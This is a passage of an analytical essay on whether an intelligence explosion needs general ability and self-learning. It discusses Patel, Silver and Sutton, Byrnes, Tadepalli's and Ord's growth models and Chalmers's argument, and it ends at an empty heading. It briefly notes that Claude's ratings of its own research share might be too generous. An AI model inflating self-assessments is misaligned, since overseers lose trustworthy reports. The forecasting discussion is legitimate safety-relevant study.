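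Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. Each student plays once and makes a mistake, and the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong for the next student to read. No student learns to play, however good the instructions become, because playing takes practice. Patel thinks text summaries of a model's work have the same flaw. For example, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

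The analogy understates how useful written instructions are. A language model is more like a musician who already plays fifty instruments and can learn a lot about another from a page of advice. Patel was also rating models from early 2025, and current ones are much better. But his point about experience doesn't depend on how good the models are. A very able new employee who forgot everything each evening would still be hard to put in charge of a long project.

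Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on Patel's podcast that companies could automate white-collar jobs within five years even if progress stalled, because data on each task is fairly easy to collect. Patel replied that models could do many of a job's tasks adequately and still be unable to build up the context that connects them. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

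Others expected the problem to matter less or to go away sooner. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued that larger systems would eventually appear to learn as people do, without a special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought models would transform society even if they never learned continually. In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Research systems have since improved, but Douglas's prediction has not yet come true for the models most people use.

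Patel's argument is stronger for jobs than for an intelligence explosion, which requires AI to do AI research rather than learn one podcaster's taste. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he addressed AI research separately. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build AGI, which people had failed to do for most of a century. He also noted that AI companies pay to train models in particular skills, such as making slides, and argued that they would not need to do this if they were about to automate their best researchers.

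Neither point is decisive. People often build systems with abilities they lack themselves, as when DeepMind's engineers made a Go program that none of them could beat. Companies may also pay for slide-making skills simply because customers will buy them this year. But DeepMind's engineers learned from months of failed experiments, and a researcher who couldn't do that would be at a serious disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage depends on how well notes and later training can replace memory.

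### The limits of human data

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, using rewards), think that models trained on human text will run out of things to learn. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that training on human text has produced very general systems, but expect superhuman abilities to come mainly from agents that learn by acting. They wrote that what models can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*).

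Their alternative is data that improves along with the learner. An agent acts, sees what happens and trains on the result. As it gets better, it reaches new situations and collects more useful data, much as AlphaGo Zero's practice games improved as it played better. The agent would also learn from long streams of experience, whereas present models mostly handle short conversations, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). Silver and Sutton expect this data eventually to dwarf the human data developers use today.

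In 2026 Silver went further, saying that systems trained on human data will not get past human knowledge. In April he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to reach superintelligence through experience and play, without imitating people. AlphaZero's chess strategies would not help it fold a protein, but Silver is betting that a more advanced version of its learning method could work in almost any field.

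Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode with the founders, describes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant correction. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent could ever reach a point where it needs no more training. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed are aiming for a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, and success at that scale would be much better evidence that forgetting can be cured than Sutton's statement is.

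If there is a reliable way to check new ideas, a model that starts with human text can still discover things people haven't. Silver's claim is too strong if it means that such a model never can. Developers train leading models on scored practice tasks as well as human text, and those tasks have produced much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. AlphaEvolve found faster routines than experts had.

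The claim is more plausible where no such check exists. As Transformer's mid-2026 article points out, language models still get most of their knowledge from text that people produced and selected, and they have trouble when it is unclear which action deserves a reward. Silver's plan would also have to overcome the large amount of experience that learning this way can take. A student driver in Florida can qualify for a licence after 50 supervised hours. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and still makes strange mistakes. Demis Hassabis gives a roughly 50% chance that AGI needs one or two more big ideas.

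### The linear algebra test

Fixed weights would hardly matter if a model could learn anything by reading about it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks it can't, and he proposed a test in the discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Developers would train a language model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

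His reason is that these networks have only a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of a subject. A model produces one token at a time, and for each token it passes the text through those layers, each of which builds on the one before. To understand eigenvectors in linear algebra, a student first has to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. She can take weeks over this, and her brain changes as she learns, so a page that made no sense in the first week makes sense in the fourth. The model's weights don't change, so at each new token it has to make sense of the whole subject again within the same few layers. Byrnes doesn't think writing notes would help, because the model would find its own notes as hard to understand as the textbook.

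One commenter disagreed that the model has to start from scratch each time, arguing that it can work out an idea, explain it clearly in writing and use the explanation as input. This gives it as many steps as it needs, provided that each idea can be put into words. The model also stores the results of earlier processing for later tokens to use. Further training could reward it for writing explanations that it can use easily. The commenter accepted that present models are bad at this and that such training would be inefficient. Byrnes largely convinced another participant, because fitting years of learning into a few layers seemed likely to fail in practice.

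Nobody in the discussion had run the experiment, and it would be expensive because linear algebra appears throughout science and computing. A developer could start with a smaller subject. The result would matter a great deal for long projects in which AI systems must invent a new field and then build on it.

This limit may matter less at the start of an intelligence explosion. The same commenter pointed out that AI research already has well-developed concepts from statistics, computer science and machine learning, which models learned in training. Many improvements might come from trying combinations of known ideas, which requires little new understanding. If so, models with fixed weights could do a lot of research before they needed a concept they couldn't pick up from their context. If the next large advance depended on a really new concept, people would have to supply it, or the developer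 would have to train it into the next model.

### Learning through successors

A model with fixed weights can still be part of something that learns. The company that made it can look at where it fails, write new training material, and train the next model on that. Each turn has four steps:

1. People, or other AI systems, use the model and record what it did.
2. The company turns failures and successes into examples or practice tasks.
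3. It adjusts the model, or trains a new one, using this material.
4. It tests the result and puts it to work, so that every copy has the improvement.

A March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, reported in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, distinguishes learning by observation from learning by action. It proposes adding a control system that decides when to use each and what deserves attention. In current AI, engineers fill that role by choosing the data, designing the training and rebuilding models that fail in new situations.

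However, none of the four steps requires a person. General models can already write practice problems, run training code and grade many kinds of answer. If they did all four steps, the company's AI systems would learn without human teachers, even though no model changed while in use. Each cycle would still take about three months for a new leading model, by Forethought's estimate.

Byrnes has objected that this kind of learning differs from human learning in more than speed. Suppose an AI has to run a restaurant. A person would start working and figure it out. A developer of language models would more likely gather huge numbers of emails and files from successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. This could be slow and expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data doesn't exist. Byrnes expects a future AI that can learn any job as people do,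 without a human or an AI having to run a research project for each one.

The reply was that the difference is real but would have little effect on the speed of take-off, which depends on whether some process can quickly and cheaply produce an AI that can do the job. People also go to school and devise ways to practise. They might well build training data for themselves if one person's practice could benefit millions of copies, as it can with AI. An advanced AI could probably manage a restaurant without special training, though the training might still be worth having.

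Byrnes agreed that if such projects were always quick, cheap and possible, what they involved wouldn't matter much for take-off. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often they would meet all three conditions, which seems to depend on what has to be learned.

| What there is to learn | Could retraining teach it? |
|---|---|
| How to use a common office program | Yes. Many people do the same tasks, and developers can build practice versions |
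| A mathematical technique | Often. A computer can generate problems and check many of the answers |
| What one employer likes | Rarely worth a training run, though notes or a small set of extra weights may help |
| How a laboratory's own software tends to fail | Yes. The laboratory has complete records |
| Which research directions will pay off | Slowly. There are few examples, and results can take months |

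Retraining is a poor way to teach a model one employer's preferences, which is the kind of case Patel describes. A company won't train a new model because one podcaster prefers shorter introductions. But AI research takes place inside the companies that train the models, and they own the records of their experiments and can use them as soon as they are ready. Retraining is therefore a better substitute for continual learning in AI research than in most other jobs. This weakens any inference from slow automation of office work to slow automation of AI research.

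Research judgement remains the hardest part. A model can practise fixing code thousands of times a day, but a company completes only a few large training runs a year. If a model chose the wrong direction, its successor might learn from the mistake, but only after the company had discovered it. Neither faster retraining nor continual learning would shorten the experiment itself.

### How much AI research models do

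The best public figures on how much AI research is automated come from the companies that have the most to gain from them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. Under human supervision, Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. If they graded the work too generously, the figures would be too high, although a constant bias would be less likely to produce such a steep rise.

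Writing code is a much poorer measure, because an AI can write most of the code while someone else decides what most of it is for. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, but even three months later Claude led only about a quarter of the research and development.

The 26% figure also doesn't mean that research had sped up by 26%. The rule that limits a system doing nine-tenths of the work to a tenfold speed-up applies here too:

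speed-up = 1 / (1 − share done by AI)

A share of 26% gives a speed-up of about 1.35, and AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. The formula leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead, which would make the real speed-up larger. It also leaves out factors that would make it smaller, since work that Claude leads still takes time and needs supervision, and much of research consists of waiting for experiments to finish.

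Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report released with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This is evidence against a runaway already being under way, but it doesn't rule out a smaller speed-up, such as a third or a half. Any effect on progress could also lag behind the automation, because the work that Claude led in August would mostly affect models released later.

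In the same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. The technology news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

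"Intern" seems a fair description. An intern who needs help with half of her successful projects can still save her supervisor a lot of time, but a supervisor with a thousand such interns would soon have time only to help them. The number of interventions per task is therefore more informative than the length of the tasks. If that number keeps falling, one researcher can direct more and more systems.

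There is less independent evidence, and it is less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the unpublished work rejected both resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

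Two cases can't establish a general rate of failure. The original authors might also have judged the results harshly, since they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Stronger models have appeared since. Still, the outcome matches the companies' own reports that models can do most of the building and testing, while people supply the questions and judge the answers.

### Closing the loop

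Even if models stopped improving today, they could still change the economy a great deal. Losing even a tenth of white-collar jobs, well under Patel's upper limit, would be a very large change, and models would keep saving researchers time. None of this would be an intelligence explosion. Researchers at each laboratory would work faster, but the gain would level off once people had learned to make full use of the tools.

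Models are still improving, and they do part of the work of building their successors, which creates a feedback loop. But as long as people choose the research questions and judge the results, the pace at which people work limits how much the loop can accelerate.

If models took over those tasks too, an intelligence explosion could happen without continual learning, because each model's lessons would pass to the next. General ability and self-learning would then both be necessary only if building successors counts as self-learning. If self-learning requires a system to learn while in use, general ability alone could be enough to start an explosion.

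Continual learning would still make it easier for AI models to develop better models. A model that remembered why last month's experiment failed would need fewer notes and less supervision, and it could use that lesson before its successor was trained. Automated researchers could also work on continual learning itself, so a laboratory might begin with general models that have fixed weights and use them to find the method.

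## Two mathematical models of whether one ingredient can replace the other

If an intelligence explosion needs both generality and self-learning, a great deal of one can't make up for too little of the other. Two papers reach similar conclusions about related quantities. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI that does some research tasks very cheaply can make up for the tasks it can't do. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks whether large improvements can make up for a long wait between them. Neither paper models generality and self-learning directly, so how well their results apply here depends largely on what their quantities stand for.

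### Research as a collection of tasks

Forethought's model and others like it treat research effort as a single number, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. It would mean that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

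Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that people can do, some of which AI can also do. The tasks complement each other, so extra output on one is worth less when another falls behind. For example, a laboratory with excellent code will make little progress if it has nobody to choose the experiments. The model holds fixed the number of human researchers, L, and the computing power that runs the AI researchers, Z. It leaves out the computing power used for training and experiments.

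Three equations describe the feedback:

progress: dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

share of research tasks AI can do: α = 1 − A^(−μ)

output per unit of computing: ν = c × A^η

- A is the level of AI technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- R is research output, from people and AI together.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. When it is below 1, doubling the research less than doubles the speed of progress.
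- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
- α is what Tadepalli calls capability. A 1% rise in A shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by about μ%.
- ν is what he calls efficiency. A 1% rise in A increases it by about η%.
- δ and c are constants that set the scale.

Better AI can do more of the tasks and gets more done with the same computers. Both effects can raise research output, which produces better AI. Multiplying ν by Z gives total AI labour, X, which Tadepalli measures in human researchers.

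### The ceiling on research

Suppose AI became unlimitedly efficient at the tasks it can do, while α stayed the same. Research would still have a ceiling, which follows from the way the model combines the output r of each task:

R = [sum over all tasks of r^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Both exponents are negative, so a smaller sum means more research. The derivation has four steps:

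1. AI's output on its own tasks grows without limit. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so those tasks drop out of the sum.
2. People leave those tasks and spread themselves evenly over the remaining share, 1−α. Each remaining task gets L/(1−α).
3. The sum is now (1−α) × (L/(1−α))^((σ−1)/σ).
4. Raising this to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the ceiling:

L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, a value from a model of automation by the research group Epoch AI. With this value, the ceiling is about 6 times what the human staff could do alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. Putting smaller amounts of AI labour into the same model shows how research approaches those ceilings.

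| AI labour, compared with human staff | Research when AI can do half the tasks | Research when AI can do 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times human-only | 11 times |
| 100 times | 5.5 times | 68 times |
| Unlimited | 5.9 times | 370 times |

Raising AI labour tenfold, from the first row to the second, adds little research when AI can do only half the tasks, but multiplies research by about six when it can do 90% of them.

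A system that does nine-tenths of the work is limited to a tenfold speed-up only when σ = 0, meaning that abundance in one task can't compensate at all for scarcity in another. The difference between 10 and 370 comes entirely from assuming that it can compensate a little. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling for 90% automation is 100, and at σ = 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, it is about 760,000. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so 370 illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

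### Returns to software research

Whether a loop speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Forethought illustrates this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can run two AI researchers.

If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers need four and a half months to write, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. In theory, the number of researchers in this second case becomes infinite after eight months. Improvements get harder in both cases, but the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty only in the second.

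The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In a fully automated loop with fixed hardware, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer. If r is 1, the doubling time stays the same. If r is 3, each takes about 37% less time, so a first doubling of one month would be followed by doublings of about 19, 12 and 8 days.

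### Why both returns must exceed one

Tadepalli splits r into two:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

The first is the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles, and the second is the number of times the ceiling doubles. His main result is that a software intelligence explosion happens only if both numbers are above one.

Research can never exceed the ceiling or the total labour available, L + X. As A rises, the ceiling grows like A^(μ/(1−σ)) and AI labour grows like A^η, so research eventually follows whichever grows more slowly. If m is the smaller of the two exponents, the growth rate of A scales as A^(λm−β). Growth accelerates only if λm is greater than β, which requires both returns to exceed one.

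If efficiency is the only thing that improves fast enough, AI produces more and more on the tasks it can do, while people struggle with the rest. The slowest-improving part of the work then limits how fast total output grows, which economists call a Baumol effect.

Capability alone fails because the number of computers is fixed, so taking on new tasks spreads the same AI labour more thinly. When AI labour equals ten times the human staff, total research can't exceed eleven times the human-only level. The first row of the table already reaches that limit at 90% automation, so automating the last tenth of tasks would add almost nothing. Efficiency improvements have the same effect as adding AI researchers. Without them, the AI workforce stays the same size while ideas get harder to find.

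### What the two quantities stand for

Tadepalli's α measures breadth within AI research, not across all fields, so a system that could only do AI research might still have an α close to 1. The result therefore supports the premise that missing abilities hold back an explosion, but only for the abilities AI research uses.

Efficiency is also different from self-learning. If engineers rewrite the code that runs an AI model with frozen weights and halve its running cost, efficiency doubles although the AI has learned nothing. Self-learning enters the mathematical model as a loop in which AI does part of the research that raises A. The kind of self-learning that best fits this loop is AI building its successors. Holding α and ν constant cuts the loop and keeps research output constant, so A still rises, but at an ever lower percentage rate. An explosion therefore needs the loop in this model,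 but this follows almost directly from keeping the number of people fixed.

The model adds the requirement that the share of tasks left to people shrink fast enough. AI doesn't have to take over every task for an explosion to occur, since α never quite reaches 1 in these equations. If α did reach 1, the ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain, which is the case Forethought starts from. Tadepalli considers his model unsuitable for full automation.

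Another limitation is that the model counts doing a task better as efficiency, so an AI with better judgement than any person about which experiments to run is equivalent to a less expensive AI with ordinary judgement. The problem of the first-year students therefore also arises within each task. Tadepalli accepts this because quantity can more plausibly replace quality within a task than across research as a whole, but he acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

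### Measuring the two returns

The technology level A has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η, μ and β separately. But over a period of steady growth, each of the returns equals a ratio of observable growth rates. For efficiency:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both rates are continuous rates per year. They mean that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold.

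The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models. It implies that the computing needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, falls by a factor of 3.2 each year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other three estimates are based on the cost of training. Efficiency returns would be about 1.4 using only the highest estimate and 0.1 using only the lowest.

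The choice of denominator matters as much. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grow by only about 23% a year, and using that rate would raise the estimated returns to about 4.4. Counting computing power for experiments as a research input would lower the estimate to 0.8. Because so many choices are defensible, the returns could well be above or below one, even though this estimate is 1.07.

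Capability is harder to observe, because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Tadepalli infers its growth from the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation nonprofit METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The formula is

capability returns = (k × s × g_h) / ((1−σ) × g_R) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

- g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon, which METR found to have doubled every 131 days since 2023.
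- s is the share of that growth that comes from better software and not from more computing power.
- k describes how quickly long tasks become rare. At 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.
- g_R is the growth rate of research effort, as before.

The value of k comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Much research takes months, so the calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. Including every task over an hour would lower k to 0.52 and reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. If σ were also zero, those returns would fall to about 0.5.

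The formula also assumes that a model can do every task up to some length and none above it. That seems doubtful for research, where deciding which of two experiments to run might take an hour and still be harder than ten hours of programming. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and average only 3.2 out of 16 on METR's messiness scale. Capability in Tadepalli's sense may therefore be growing more slowly than one would infer from the time horizon.

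### How often both conditions hold

To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges covering the published evidence. Efficiency returns exceeded one in 56% of the combinations and capability returns in 85%, but both exceeded one in only 49%. In another 37%, only capability returns were high enough.

The 49% is the share of draws that produced a software intelligence explosion, using distributions that Tadepalli chose and a model that leaves out the supply of computing for experiments. He says it is not the probability of an explosion. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws where efficiency progress was slowest,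 and it occurred in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

This ranking conflicts with a common intuition that the things AI can't do will hold it back. The intuition could still be right if METR's tasks make AI's abilities look broader than they are, because overestimating capability growth would also make efficiency look like the tighter limit.

Most other estimates of r are in a similar range. Tadepalli compares his estimate with those of Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues. Forethought cites several more from Epoch AI and gives an overall judgement.

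| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, efficiency only | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
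| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Epoch AI |
| AI software overall | none | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware | Forethought |

In Forethought's analysis, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from estimates like these and raise them, because most cover only the efficiency of training. Better tools and fine-tuning multiply those gains, perhaps doubling r, and new capabilities might double it again, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power and could find methods that worked only at larger scales.

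Tadepalli's division gives some reason to doubt the upward adjustment. A new capability that lets AI do another research task raises the ceiling but adds no AI labour, so it can't make up for low efficiency returns. Adding all capability gains to a single r could therefore make an explosion look more likely than it is. This objection applies to only part of the adjustment, because getting better at tasks AI already does counts as efficiency in his model.

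With r so close to one, a lasting acceleration would be hard to recognise at first. At r = 1.07, each doubling in Forethought's simple loop takes about 96% as long as the last. At r = 0.99, the median of the lower return in Tadepalli's simulations, each doubling takes slightly longer than the last. If the doubling time started at 30 days, after three doublings it would be 26 days at r = 1.07 and 31 days at r = 0.99. After ten doublings, when the software had improved a thousandfold, it would be 19 days at r = 1.07 and 32 days at r = 0.99.

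### Kinds of growth

In Tadepalli's model, any lasting acceleration makes A reach infinity by a finite date. Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field actually expects this. But the shape of the curve still shows what would have to keep improving for growth to continue. Ord distinguishes three kinds of growth.

| Kind of growth | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
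| Exponential | dA/dt = A | Every doubling takes the same time |
| Faster than exponential | dA/dt = A log A | Doublings get shorter, but A is finite at every date |
| Singular | dA/dt = A² | A passes every finite level before some date |

Singular growth has a vertical asymptote, meaning that the curve steepens without limit as it approaches a particular date. In many models, dA/dt is proportional to A raised to a fixed power. Any power above one then gives singular growth, so the middle row never appears. It does appear under other assumptions, such as when A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of A because colleagues help each other a little.

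Ord thinks the middle kind matters because real improvement comes in steps. If this kind depended only on such special equations, he would regard it as a footnote. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, audio feedback builds up in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to travel between them. Similarly, an AI that helps design its successor has to wait before the successor can help design the next one, but this wait may last months.

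### Generation time

Ord calls the length of one full turn of the loop the generation time. With steps instead of smooth change, singular growth requires two things:

1. The generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period.
2. The improvements must add up to more than any finite amount.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many cycles can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If both conditions hold, all the cycles finish before a certain date, and by then A has exceeded every finite limit.

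Suppose the first cycle takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The lengths, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, add up to 24 months. Now suppose instead that no cycle can take less than three months.

| Cycle | Finished, if each takes half as long as the last | Finished, if none can take under 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 12 | month 12 |
| 2 | month 18 | month 18 |
| 3 | month 21 | month 21 |
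| 4 | month 22.5 | month 24 |
| 6 | month 23.6 | month 30 |
| 10 | month 23.98 | month 42 |

The two loops are identical for the first 21 months. By month 24, the first has in theory completed infinitely many cycles and the second only four. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a loop like the first, in which AI designs faster computers, runs on them and then designs the next ones in half the time.

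Singular growth, in which ability reaches a vertical asymptote, requires both large enough improvements and cycles that shorten fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Suppose the generation time falls in proportion to 1/n, where n counts the cycles, and each cycle multiplies ability by a factor that itself grows explosively. Ability rises extremely fast but never reaches a vertical asymptote. If the generation time falls in proportion to 1/n^1.01 instead, adding just 1/n to ability in each cycle is enough for singular growth.

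### Models that improve only through new training runs

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making method might take decades, and finding a better way to train a language model might take months. An agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the underlying model never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which improved its tools around a frozen language model, fits that expectation.

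He doesn't compare fixed-weight models with models that learn while in use, but his theorem applies to both. If a model can improve substantially only through a new training run, its generation time can't be shorter than the run. As long as training takes some minimum time, growth can't be singular, no matter how much better each new model is. Continual learning might lower that minimum a great deal, but it probably wouldn't remove it, because a system still needs time to act, see what happened and change.

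Forethought is more optimistic about shortening training. If better algorithms made training 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson suggest that if each run is somewhat faster than the last, training time could eventually approach zero. By Ord's theorem, that isn't quite enough for singular growth. For example, if runs took 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on (12 months divided by each run's place in the sequence), their lengths would approach zero. But the first hundred would take about five years, and an infinite number would never be finished.

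An explosion in the ordinary sense doesn't need a vertical asymptote. If every three-month cycle doubled ability, ability would grow 16-fold each year. That is very fast, but it is exponential, so the growth rate would have stopped rising once the cycles stopped getting shorter. If successive cycles instead multiplied ability by 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, ability would grow about a thousandfold in the first year and 67 million-fold in the second. The growth rate would then keep rising even though each cycle still took three months. The wait for retraining therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, provided that each new model improves enough on the last.

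Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it. In the note's spreadsheet model, an explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion lasts more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second.

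Ord thinks it quite plausible that growth will first accelerate as AI takes over research and shortens the cycle, then settle into a faster exponential when the cycle can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He also stresses that a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the shape of the curve stayed the same, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

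### What measured growth can't settle

Ord's argument also weakens any forecast based on measured returns, including Tadepalli's. Whether growth is singular depends on how the whole process behaves as ability rises, so a few years of returns above one can't show that it is. Tadepalli extrapolates from recent data to long-run behaviour by assuming that η, μ and β never change. Ord would still count returns above one as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also want to know whether they are rising or falling and how short the cycle can become. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

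Some measures can also go to infinity without AI becoming general. If a model never failed at the kinds of computer tasks METR uses, its time horizon would be infinite, although it might still learn slowly or lack originality. Ord makes the same point about efficiency. He says models in which AI only becomes cheaper to run describe a "labour explosion", and he isn't sure that present designs would excel at every kind of intellectual work even with unlimited computing power. They might still do poorly in fields with no reliable way to score an answer.

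## Whether both ingredients together would be enough

An AI system with both general ability and self-learning could take on any kind of intellectual work and improve without waiting for people to teach it. That makes an intelligence explosion possible, but it would happen only if each improvement made the next come sooner. Chalmers, Patel and Byrnes each give a reason to expect very rapid progress from such a system. Chalmers points to AI that builds its successors, Patel to many copies that learn on the job, and Byrnes to a learning method like the brain's.

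### Chalmers's chain of successors

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument into explicit steps. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than any person. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
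3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Soon" means within decades, which Chalmers considers conservative. Each step also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a war or a decision to stop, that keeps capable systems from using their ability to create other systems.

Step 1 already holds if a general, self-taught system exists. Step 2 depends on having an extendible method of making intelligent systems, meaning one that people can easily improve to make more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer may not be either, since a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers who had trained a human-level AI could improve the algorithm or train for longer.

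Step 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and G′(x) the intelligence of the best system that x could create. Whenever a is more intelligent than b, the thesis says that

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Suppose people build an AI that is 10% more intelligent than they are. According to the thesis, that AI can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th system would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence would level off at about 21% above the human level, even if the chain never ended.

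An intelligence explosion therefore also requires the proportionality thesis to be true, and neither generality nor self-learning guarantees that. Even if a system could do everything and build its own successor, each successor might be harder to improve than the last.

Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. In this version, an explosion could begin with a narrow system, which would become general later if the abilities are correlated closely enough.

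He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle to the chain itself. But he expected that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be a lack of motivation. Governments might ban the research, or AI+ systems might see no benefit in creating their replacements. The two ingredients give a system the capacity to improve AI, but an explosion also requires that people or the system want to use that capacity.

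### Patel's pooled experience

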